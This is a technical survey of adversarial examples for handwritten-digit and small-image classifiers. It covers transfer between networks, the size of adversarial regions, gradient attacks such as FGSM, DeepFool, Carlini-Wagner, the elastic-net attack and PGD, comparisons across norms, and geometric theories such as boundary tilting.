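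Perturbations also transfer better in one direction than the other. Those made for the 100-100 network raise the error of the softmax model with λ = 0.0001 to 28.9%, about 22 points above its baseline, while those made for the softmax model make the network misclassify only 2% of digits. The two sets of perturbations are almost equal in size (0.058 and 0.062), so size doesn't explain the difference.

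Because of the attack's design, the results probably understate how well adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. An L-BFGS perturbation ends just past the decision boundary of the classifier under attack. If another classifier's boundary lies slightly farther in the same direction, that classifier still labels the digit correctly.

### Networks that share no training images

In one experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested this with larger perturbations and also checked whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves, then trained a 100-100 network and a 123-456 network on the first half and another 100-100 network on the second. They attacked test digits, then scaled every perturbation up to an RMS distortion of 0.1.

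| Perturbation computed for | RMS | 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100-100, first half | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| 123-456, first half | 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 100-100, second half | 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| 100-100, first half | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| 123-456, first half | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
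| 100-100, second half | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Minimal-length perturbations made for the first 100-100 network raised the error of the network trained on the other half of the data from 2.1% to 5.9%, a difference of about ten digits if the sample was again about 256. After the perturbations were stretched, the error was 43%, while noise of the same size produced only 2.7%. Perturbations that seem specific to one network at minimal length therefore point in a direction that also increases the error of a network trained on entirely different images.

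Shared training data still increases transfer. Stretched perturbations made the other network trained on the same half misclassify 96% or 98% of digits, but made networks trained on the opposite half misclassify only 22% to 50%. The experiment shows that transfer doesn't require shared images, but both halves come from the same collection of handwriting, scanned and centred the same way, so it doesn't test transfer to a network trained on a different collection.

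The experiment also does not distinguish between explanations based on the manifold. Two networks could share a weakness in directions normal to the manifold, where neither had training data. They could also rely on the same real features of digits, which the attacker then changes.

The formula that Szegedy and colleagues print for the stretching doesn't produce these results if read literally. It is

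x + 0.1 (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂,

where x′ is the adversarial digit. If the denominator is the L2 norm, the new perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.1 and an RMS distortion of 0.1/28 = 0.0036, about 17 times smaller than before. The formula gives a distortion of 0.1 only if the norm means the RMS change per pixel. They also describe the change from 0.06 to 0.1 as an increase of 40%, but it is 67%.

### The space around an adversarial digit

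Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely find. Tabacof and Valle investigated how large these pockets are. They ran the L-BFGS attack on a softmax regression with a test error of about 7.5% and a convolutional network with a test error of 0.8%. For each, they used 125 test digits that the classifier labelled correctly and gave each digit a random target label.

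They then added Gaussian noise to each original digit and each adversarial one, 100 times at every noise level, and recorded whether the classifier output the original label, the target label or another one. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the perturbation, so its standard deviation was about 0.18 to 5.7 times the perturbation's.

Many adversarial digits kept their wrong label under this noise. To remove the wrong label completely, the noise had to be considerably stronger than the perturbation that had produced it, though some digits lost the label under much weaker noise than others. The original digits' labels were far more stable. On MNIST, Tabacof and Valle got similar results with Gaussian noise and with noise of the same variance drawn from the heavy-tailed distribution of the perturbations themselves.

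They concluded that adversarial images are not isolated points and that many occupy fairly dense regions of pixel space. These classifiers cannot have isolated adversarial images, because their scores are continuous functions of the pixels. If they misclassify an image by any margin, they also misclassify every image close enough to it, though how far that region extends is an open question.

Other studies seem to contradict the second part. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) infers that adversarial examples fill very little of the space around an image, since otherwise a few samples of random noise would find one. In experiments on photographs, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found that random perturbations five times as long as the adversarial one typically caused errors on fewer than 5% of images.

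A flat boundary reconciles the two views. Suppose a digit lies 1.62 from such a boundary and is given noise with a standard deviation of 0.058 per pixel, which makes the noise about as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. The digit crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it at least 28 standard deviations in one direction, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷². Random sampling around the original would therefore almost never find the wrong region, even though that region fills half of space. But if noise of any strength is added to an adversarial digit just past the boundary, the digit stays on the wrong side about half the time.

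On this account, adversarial digits are less stable than the originals partly because the attack puts them right at the boundary. A longer perturbation in the same direction would produce a more stable adversarial digit. The softmax model matched the predictions for a flat boundary more closely than the convolutional network did. More of its adversarial digits returned to the correct label under weak noise than the network's did, but more also kept the wrong label under strong noise.

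In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary around correctly classified images instead of adversarial ones. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close between these directions too. This is good evidence against narrow, isolated spikes, and they cite it as support for Tabacof and Valle. But CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so even 50 directions in which the boundary is close are few enough for random noise to miss.

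The volume of the wrong region doesn't show where adversarial digits lie relative to the data manifold. A manifold with at most 152 dimensions has no volume in a 784-dimensional space, so any region with volume lies almost entirely off the manifold, though it can still contain part of it. An ordinary misclassified test digit also has a region of wrong answers around it, yet it would still be considered on the manifold. The noise is also mostly perpendicular to the manifold, so the probes test little of what happens along it.

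### Training on the adversarial examples

When Szegedy and colleagues added a changing pool of adversarial examples to the training data, a 100-100 network reached a test error below 1.2%. They report that a network of this size has an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. On 10,000 test digits, that is at least 40 fewer errors than with weight decay, but perhaps only about ten fewer than with dropout, which is within sampling error.

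Szegedy and colleagues saw the gain only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the pixels, kept a separate pool of examples for each layer, and used each pool to train the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input. Because a perturbed hidden-layer output need not correspond to any image, the result is weak evidence that adversarial digits themselves help a network learn about handwriting. The researchers called these results preliminary and didn't report how much distortion it took to fool the retrained network.

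In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) measured the robustness of a convolutional MNIST network after training it on adversarial examples from an L-infinity version of the L-BFGS attack. The network appeared more robust than before when they repeated that attack, but not when they used linear programming to search the region around each digit where the network is exactly linear. The extra training had protected the network against the perturbations that L-BFGS tends to find, but other perturbations of similar size still fooled it.

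## Other gradient attacks on digit classifiers

The L-BFGS attack searches for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Other gradient attacks have a different goal, measure the perturbation's length differently, or compute fewer gradients. These choices affect how the altered digits look and how far they can be from real digits.

### Descent within a distance limit

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe an attack that first appeared in 2013, shortly before the L-BFGS attack. The classifier has two classes and a score g(x), which is positive for the class of the original image x⁰. The attacker's problem is to

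minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance and d_max is the most the attacker may change. An image just past the decision boundary isn't enough for this attacker, because a defender could correct its label by moving the boundary slightly. The attack therefore keeps lowering the score for as long as the limit allows. At each step it moves the image a fixed distance against the gradient of g, and if the image is now too far from x⁰, it moves it back to the edge of the allowed region.

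On MNIST, Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. Training this kind of classifier favours a wide gap between the boundary and the nearest images. They measured distance in the L1 norm and let the attack change the image by a total of 5,000 grey levels (19.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. The attack took 500 steps of 10 grey levels each. The classifier reliably labelled the altered 3 a 7, but the image only weakly resembled one.

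They warn that this kind of descent can end in a region with no data. The score g estimates how likely each class is for a given image, not how likely the image is. Training penalises errors on real images, so it hardly constrains g in empty regions, where g may be low or high for no good reason. An attacker who has only an approximate copy of the classifier can't be confident that an image from such a region will fool the original.

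Their remedy is to reward the attack for staying near known images of the target class:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁ / h).

The sum is a kernel density estimate over n images xᵢ that the classifier labels 7, and it roughly measures how common images like x are among those 7s. Each xᵢ contributes almost 1 if x is very close to it and almost 0 if x is far away, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. The sum has no effect on the attack when λ = 0. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

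The density term is an early attempt to keep an adversarial digit near the data, but it pulls the image towards several 7s at once, and blending them with the original 3 gives overlapping strokes that nobody would write. At most 100 images are also too few to estimate the density well in a 784-dimensional space. The more the image looks like a 7, the less clear it is that its true label is still 3.

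The density term helped the attacker more in the paper's main experiment, on software that detects malicious PDF files. It made linear classifiers harder to fool, because the attack followed a less direct path. But it helped against neural networks, because their output g was almost flat far from the boundary and gradient descent on g alone often couldn't start.

### The fast gradient sign method

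The single-gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues limits the L-infinity norm, so no pixel may change by more than ε. If g now stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small perturbation r raises the loss by about Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ. Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, and no term can exceed ε|gᵢ|. The attacker reaches this maximum for every pixel at once by moving each one the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient:

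r = ε sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

The loss then rises by about ε‖g‖₁. The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny influence on the loss moves as far as one with a large influence.

The formula also reflects their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, the perturbation changes the score by εmn, because the small changes to individual pixels all push the score in the same direction. This change grows in proportion to n, so it can be large when there are many pixels, even though the perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε.

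Take the classifier from the earlier two-class example, with a margin of 2 and a weight vector of L2 norm 4, and suppose that all 784 weights have the same size. Each is then 4/28 = 0.143, and together they have an L1 norm of 784 × 0.143 = 112. The attack reaches the boundary when

ε = 2/112 = 0.018,

or less than 5 of the 255 grey levels. Each pixel changes the score by only 0.0026, but 784 such changes make 2. An image of 4 by 4 pixels with weights of the same size would need ε = 0.875, almost the whole range from black to white.

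In their MNIST experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25. A softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on the altered digits.

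A change of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes of this size, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. If pixel values aren't limited, the attack on the logistic regression adds the same pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7. The researchers found that this pattern, which consists of the signs of the weights, doesn't look related to 3s and 7s to a person. The directions in which a handwritten digit can vary depend on its shape, so a single pattern for all digits is unlikely to follow the data manifold.

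The method's success is only weak evidence for the linear explanation, because at ε = 0.25 even a roughly correct direction may be enough to fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner tested linearity more directly. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test digits to its adversarial example and found that the target label's score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

A single gradient is often not accurate enough to make a classifier output a chosen label. In one test, the fast gradient sign method turned only 42% of digits into a randomly chosen wrong digit, whatever the value of ε. Later geometric theories also cast doubt on whether linearity is the cause of adversarial examples.

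### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the linear approximation repeatedly to look for a short perturbation. For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest perturbation follows from the distance formula. For a network with score f, DeepFool pretends that the network is linear around the current image xᵢ, and steps to where the boundary would then be:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².

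It then computes a new gradient and repeats the step until the label changes. The paper describes this as a form of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero.

Suppose the score along DeepFool's path is 2 − 4t + t², where t is the distance travelled and the boundary is where the score is zero. The slope at the start is −4, so the first step has length 2/4 = 0.5. The score there is still 0.25 because the slope has flattened to −3. The second step has length 0.25/3 = 0.083, and the third has length 0.002. The boundary is at t = 0.586. Steps like these can approach a boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%.

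With ten digits, the attack applies the linear approximation to all nine boundaries and steps towards the nearest one. That boundary may not belong to the digit with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring digit can have a nearer boundary if small pixel changes close the score gap quickly.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On a laptop, it took 50 milliseconds per digit for a fully connected network and 110 for a convolutional one, while the L-BFGS attack took more than 2 seconds and more than 4 seconds, respectively. The fast gradient sign method took 10 and 20 milliseconds, but its perturbations were much larger. With ε just large enough to fool each network on 90% of digits, the perturbations' L2 norm was 39% of the image's norm for the fully connected network and 100% for the convolutional one, compared with 11% and 20% for DeepFool.

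Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also magnified a DeepFool perturbation that changed a network's classification from 1 to 7. They use the result to illustrate that a large enough perturbation can change which digit the image actually shows. In this example, the direction to the nearest decision boundary must have partly followed a real difference between the digits. The example may not be typical, because adding one bar is enough to turn a 1 into a 7.

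### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the aim of the L-BFGS attack but replaced the loss. For a target label l, their L2 attack minimises

‖r‖² + C · max(max_{k≠l} z_k − z_l, 0),

where z_k is the network's score for digit k before the softmax. The second term is the target's deficit against the highest-scoring other digit. It reaches zero when the target catches up and stays there, so nothing pushes the image deeper into the target's region.

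In the two-class example, a perturbation of length t against the weight vector leaves a deficit of 2 − 4t, so the attack minimises t² + C · max(2 − 4t, 0). If C is at least 0.25, the solution is t = 0.5, exactly on the boundary, and raising C further does not move it. Cross-entropy loss with the same squared norm lacks this advantage. Its solution moves further past the boundary as C grows, from t = 0.67 at C = 1 to t = 1.69 at C = 100, because the cross-entropy continues to fall after the label has changed. In a real network the optimiser moves in finite steps, and the deficit term still dominates the early steps if C is too large, so Carlini and Wagner also search for a good value of C.

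They attribute the weakness of other losses to the flatness of the softmax. Near the original image, the target's probability is close to zero and barely responds to small changes. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ there, but about 1/2 at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore around a million times too large at the end. Biggio and colleagues found the same kind of flatness in their networks.

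The argument applies to losses based on the probability itself. Carlini and Wagner extend it to the cross-entropy, but in the two-class example the gradient of the cross-entropy is largest at the original image, at 3.52, and falls to 2 at the boundary. The cross-entropy more plausibly gives poor results because it depends on all ten scores and keeps falling after the attack has succeeded.

The attack also has its own way of keeping pixels between 0 and 1. It writes each pixel as

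xᵢ + rᵢ = (tanh(vᵢ) + 1)/2

and searches over v. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of v gives a valid pixel. The attacker can then use Adam, an optimiser common in network training that doesn't handle pixel limits itself. This change of variables matters less than the loss. With the best loss and a random target label, the average L2 norm was 3.47, compared with 3.41 when they simply clipped the pixels after each step. Using the cross-entropy instead of the best loss gave the 4.35 mentioned earlier.

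These averages come from Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses, and for some reason they are much higher than those of the finished attack. Against a convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy, the finished attack succeeded on every digit, with perturbations whose average L2 norm was 1.76 for a random wrong label, 1.36 for the easiest and 2.60 for the hardest. DeepFool, which accepts any wrong label, needed an average of 2.11 on the same network, about 55% more than the Carlini-Wagner attack needed for the easiest label.

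Carlini and Wagner thought almost all the altered digits looked the same as the originals. One exception was a 7 that the attack turned into a 6.

They also ran the attacks from a completely black image, looking for the smallest change that made the network assign each label. The network already classified the black image as a 1, and none of the images it classified as other digits were recognisable. An earlier, weaker attack had produced some recognisable digits in the same test. These images aren't adversarial examples, because the black image has no true digit to preserve. But they support Biggio and colleagues' warning that a classifier's outputs away from the data may be meaningless.

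### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

‖r‖₂² + β‖r‖₁ + C · max(max_{k≠l} z_k − z_l, 0).

When β = 0, this is the same as the previous attack. Statisticians call a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties an elastic net, and use it to select a few useful variables from many. Here it favours perturbations that leave most pixels unchanged.

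The L1 norm has a kink where a pixel's change is zero. Chen and colleagues found that the change of variables handled this badly: varying β had almost no effect on the perturbations. They use an algorithm that alternates between two operations instead:

1. Take a gradient step on the two smooth terms, the squared L2 norm and the score deficit.
2. Compare each pixel with the original. If it differs by no more than β, restore its original value. Otherwise move it back towards the original by β, and keep it between 0 and 1.

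With β = 0.001, for example, pixel changes of 0.0008, 0.02 and −0.4 become 0, 0.019 and −0.399. One round makes little difference, but the attack runs for 1,000 rounds. A pixel stays changed only if the gradient repeatedly pushes it away from its original value. The attacker then picks one of the successful images from the run. Chen and colleagues tried picking the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty and the one with the smallest L1 norm.

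On MNIST, the L1 rule produced changes with an average L1 norm of 14.1, compared with 22.5 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the average largest pixel change rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Both attacks succeeded on every digit. Chen and colleagues describe the altered images as visually indistinguishable from the originals. This is hard to accept for MNIST, where a change of 0.77 turns a black background pixel light grey.

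### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced, returns to a fixed limit on the perturbation. It takes many small gradient-sign steps instead of one large one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the usual rule:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓ loss(xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection that returns the image to the allowed set. For the L-infinity norm, the projection moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The attack also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

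The search begins at a random point within the limit. In Durgule's tests, each step is a quarter of ε, so with ε = 0.2 the step is 0.05. Suppose a black pixel starts with a random change of −0.12, which the pixel limits reset to 0. If the gradient points towards a brighter value, the pixel rises to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, then stays there. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the pixel can come back down, which a single step doesn't allow. Twenty steps could move a pixel a total distance of 5ε, more than twice the width of its allowed range.

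The random start matters because the gradient at the original image may be unusually small or point in a poor direction. The attacker usually repeats the search from several starting points and counts the classifier as fooled if any succeeds. Madry and colleagues argued that many starts ended at similarly high losses, so PGD approximates the worst that any gradient-only attack can do. This empirical argument can fail if a defence hides the useful gradients, so later evaluations often add other attacks.

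Durgule used 20 steps and three random starts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. He trained one small convolutional network normally and two on PGD examples, with limits of 0.1 and 0.2. The loss levelled off before the last step, so 20 steps seem to have been enough for these networks.

He also recorded the path of the attack for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had substantially different accuracy under attack, but their losses rose similarly and their successive gradients agreed to a similar extent. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first error. A smooth path is therefore not a reliable sign of a robust classifier, at least for small networks on images like these.

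### Distortions on one kind of network

Many of the distortions above come from different networks, so they can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues ran most of these attacks on one MNIST network with 1,000 correctly classified test digits. The DeepFool figure in the table comes from Carlini and Wagner, whose network had the same design. For the fast and iterative gradient methods, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest distortion limit that worked on each digit. The averages include only successful attacks.

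| Attack | Wrong label | Success | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Equivalent pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | Random | 42.5% | 127.2 | 6.09 | 0.30 | 436 |
| Fast gradient, L2 version | Random | 34.6% | 39.2 | 3.28 | 0.75 | 142 |
| Iterative gradient sign | Random | 100% | 71.4 | 3.47 | 0.23 | 423 |
| Iterative gradient, L2 version | Random | 100% | 30.3 | 2.41 | 0.56 | 158 |
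| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Random | 100% | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 130 |
| Elastic-net, L1 rule | Random | 100% | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.77 | 41 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Easiest | 100% | 13.9 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 102 |
| DeepFool | Any | 100% | not given | 2.11 | not given | not given |

The last column is (L1/L2)², calculated from the averages. If an attack changed n pixels by equal amounts and left the rest alone, this ratio would be n, so it is a rough measure of how widely the attack spreads its changes.

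Taking ten small gradient-sign steps instead of one raised the success rate from 42.5% to 100% and reduced the average L2 norm from 6.09 to 3.47. This method is the closest in the table to PGD, but it starts at the original image rather than at a random point.

The strength of an attack also depends on the norm used to measure it, so a comparison of attacks is incomplete without the norm. Each attack designed for a particular norm does best by that norm and worse by at least one of the others. For a random label, the elastic-net attack has the smallest L1 norm, Carlini-Wagner the smallest L2 norm, and iterative gradient sign the smallest L-infinity norm.

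All these results except those from Durgule's study date from 2013 to 2017 and are now mainly of historical interest as measures of robustness. But the way each norm spreads a perturbation over the image still applies, because it follows from the mathematics.

### How the norm shapes the picture

A linear classifier with uneven weights shows the differences clearly. The margin is still 2 and the weights still have an L2 norm of 4, but 16 pixels have weights of size 0.8 and the other 768 have weights of size 0.087. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the smallest perturbations that reach the boundary are as follows.

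| Norm that the attack minimises | Change to strong pixels | Change to weak pixels | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity | 0.025 each | 0.025 each | 19.8 | 0.71 | 0.025 |
| L2 | 0.10 each | 0.011 each | 9.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| L1 | 1, 1 and 0.5 on three pixels | None | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

An L-infinity limit of ε applies to each pixel separately, so the attack changes every pixel that has any influence. On a digit this produces speckle across the background, because the attack turns some black pixels grey but can't darken the others. The fast gradient sign figures are consistent with this. An average L1 norm of 127.2 with a largest change of 0.30 corresponds to about 430 pixels changing by the full amount. The remaining 350 or so are probably mostly black pixels that the attack can't darken further.

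The squared L2 norm penalizes large changes to one pixel heavily, so the attack spreads its changes in proportion to each pixel's influence on the classifier's output. The resulting perturbation consists of smooth grey patches that are stronger where the classifier is more sensitive and too faint to notice almost everywhere else.

Under the L1 norm, the most efficient method is to change the most influential pixel as far as it will go, then the next one, which leaves a few bright or dark dots on a digit. (In the example, these are the three altered pixels if their weights are slightly larger than those of the other strong pixels.) In the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, the attack on a linear classifier likewise added the keyword with the largest weight until it reached its maximum count, then moved on to the next.

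Carlini and Wagner developed an attack that minimises the number of altered pixels. It repeatedly runs their L2 attack, each time finding the pixel whose change contributes least to the result and excluding it from later runs. Changing an average of 16 pixels, about 2% of the image, was enough to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, but the changes were visible. Their L-infinity attack needed an average limit of 0.16 on the change to each pixel, and all but a few of its changes were hard to notice.

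Some attacks are named after a norm they are not designed to minimise. The L1 version of the fast gradient method that Chen and colleagues tested moves the image along the plain gradient, as the L2 version does, and uses the L1 norm only to set the length of the step. When applied repeatedly, both versions spread their changes over the equivalent of about 160 pixels, compared with 41 for the elastic-net attack.

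### The shortest perturbation or a fixed allowance

L-BFGS, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the elastic-net attack search for a small perturbation and usually end just past the decision boundary. The attack of Biggio and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method and PGD are designed to raise the loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. They can continue past the point where the label changes, because the loss can still rise.

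An attacker can convert one kind into the other. Trying several values of ε and keeping the smallest that succeeds turns the fast gradient sign method into a search for a short perturbation, as in the table. Carlini and Wagner's attack can be converted in the other direction by requiring the target's score to exceed every other score by a margin κ. Chen and colleagues used this setting to transfer attacks to a second MNIST network, trained with a defence called distillation. Few of the images fooled it with κ = 0, but with a large margin, nearly 88% of the Carlini-Wagner images and nearly 99% of the elastic-net images did. Szegedy and colleagues similarly found that L-BFGS perturbations transferred more often when stretched.

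The two kinds of attack can leave digits at very different distances from the data manifold, because the length of a perturbation limits how far it can move a digit away. The average length is 1.97 for the Carlini-Wagner attack with a random label. For a gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.25, the length is about 5.2 if 430 pixels change by the full ε, and 7 if all of them do. When a study finds PGD images far from the manifold, the distance may therefore reflect the size of the allowed perturbation more than any tendency of the classifier to make errors off the manifold.

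The norm also affects the perturbation's direction. In the example with uneven weights, the L2 perturbation is parallel to the weight vector. The L-infinity perturbation is at 45 degrees to it, so half of its squared length has no effect on the score. For the L1 perturbation, this share is eight-ninths. If these ineffective parts are unrelated to handwriting, at least four-fifths of their squared length should be normal to the manifold, by most estimates of its dimension. Speckle and isolated dots can therefore take a digit off the manifold even when the classifier relies entirely on real features of handwriting. L2 perturbations are better evidence about the classifier because, apart from the limits on pixel values, their direction depends only on its gradient.

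## Geometric theories of why adversarial examples lie close to the data

An L2 attack moves a digit against the classifier's gradient, so a theory of adversarial examples has to explain why the gradient is so large and why it has the direction it does. Several theories attribute both to the shape of the data, but they predict different divisions of a perturbation r into its tangent part r_T and normal part r_N.

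### Scattered pockets

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples form a set that has very low probability and is "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A dense set has members arbitrarily close to every point, so an attacker would find an adversarial example next to almost any test image.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, constructed a classifier that fits this description. It classifies numbers as positive or negative, and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier has no test error. Yet misclassified numbers lie arbitrarily close to every test number.

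They object that nobody had described how training could produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks, but their softmax regressions, which have flat boundaries between digits, were vulnerable too. Taken literally, the analogy also conflicts with how many networks compute. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs, divides pixel space into finitely many pieces and is linear on each. Its decision boundary therefore consists of finitely many flat facets, which can't pass arbitrarily close to every image.

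A looser version, with many small, separate pockets, is still possible. If the pockets were unrelated to the manifold, r would have no preferred direction relative to it, and the tangent share of r's squared length would be about d/784, as for random noise. Two networks would also have pockets unrelated to each other's. Stretched perturbations transfer between networks trained on different digits, which is evidence against unrelated pockets.

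### Doubts about the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin also reject Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that a linear model becomes vulnerable because many small pixel changes add up. The perturbation's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so does the original image's score, w · x. The ratio between the two then stays constant.

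To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation and added a little noise at both sizes. A linear support vector machine had a 2.7% error rate on each version. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the RMS change per pixel fell only slightly, from 0.164 to 0.155.

The enlarged digits are a favourable case for this argument because neighbouring pixels repeat the same information, so their contributions to the score w · x tend to have the same sign. If the signs were random, the sum of the contributions would grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, more slowly than the perturbation's effect on the score. The experiment shows that adding pixels is not enough to make a classifier more vulnerable, though dimension could still matter in other cases.

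Their other counterexample is a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient turns the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which changes the image's true class. So a linear classifier can have adversarial examples, but linearity alone does not produce them.

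### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples depend on the angle of the decision boundary. Real images occupy a thin part of pixel space, and a boundary can separate the classes well there while being tilted so far toward the images that it lies close to all of them.

The lean is the angle δ between the weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. At δ = 0, the classifier picks the class whose average image is nearer. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, its distance from each one is half the gap between them times cos δ. A lean of 60° halves this distance, and a lean of 83° cuts it to about an eighth.

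Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only if the images vary in the direction of the tilt. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 along the original weight vector's main direction and 0.001 along another direction, z. Increasing the boundary's tilt towards z from 9° to 81° changes the classifier's labels for only 0.2% of the images. But it multiplies the typical distance to the boundary by cos 81° / cos 9°, reducing it to about 16% of its original value. If the images don't vary along z at all, no labels change, however close the tilt comes to 90°.

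On the original 3s and 7s, the lean depended strongly on regularisation, the penalty on large weights. It was 4° with the strongest penalty Tanay and Griffin tried and 83° with the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. With the strongest penalty, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. As the penalty weakened, the weights spread first into directions in which the digits vary a lot, and later into directions in which they vary little, by which point they looked like random noise.

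They conjecture that deep networks have close adversarial examples for the same reason, a nonlinear kind of tilting caused by overfitting. Two of their results complicate this link by showing that an extreme tilt can occur without the rise in test error that normally reveals overfitting. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, test error was only 1.2%, but the tilt reached 85.5°, and changing pixels at the edge of the image, away from the digit, could change the label. When they rescaled the principal components instead, test error was 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the label, because the rescaling had magnified rounding errors as if they were data.

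The tilting theory predicts that the perturbation r points mainly along directions of low variance. A network with close adversarial examples whose perturbations lay mostly in high-variance directions would be a clear exception. But a low-variance direction is not the same as a direction normal to the data manifold. Variance is a property of the whole dataset, while the tangent directions change from one image to the next, so a curved manifold of few dimensions can produce variance in hundreds of directions. Only about 145 of the 783 directions perpendicular to the line between the average 3 and the average 7 had no variance, although most estimates of the manifold's dimension imply more than 600 normal directions at every image.

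### A linear classifier with tangent and normal weights

If the data lie on a flat surface through the origin, the tangent directions are the same everywhere and the effect of tilting is easy to calculate. The weight vector is the sum of a tangent part w_T and a normal part w_N. For an image x on the surface, w_N · x = 0, so its score is w_T · x + b. Classifiers with the same w_T and b therefore give the same score to any given real image, even if their normal weights differ.

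Suppose that w_T has norm 1, w_N has norm 3 and an image has a margin of 2. An attacker who stays on the surface can use only w_T, so the shortest perturbation has length 2/1 = 2. An attacker who can leave it moves directly against w, which has norm √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. The shortest perturbation is then

r = −2w / ‖w‖² = −0.2w, with ‖r‖ = 2/3.16 = 0.63.

It consists of a step of 0.6 off the surface, which lowers the score by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and a step of 0.2 along the surface, which lowers the score by only 0.2.

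| Norm of w_N | Shortest r along the data | Shortest r overall | Tangent part | Normal part | Tangent share of ‖r‖² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.198 | 1% |

All four classifiers have the same accuracy on real images, so telling them apart takes an adversarial example rather than a test set. An adversarial example works because in each row ‖r‖/‖r_T‖ equals ‖w‖/‖w_T‖, which is also the factor by which the attack gets harder when it must stay on the surface. When the normal component of w has norm 3, all of these ratios are 3.16. They should also agree for a network that is nearly linear around a digit.

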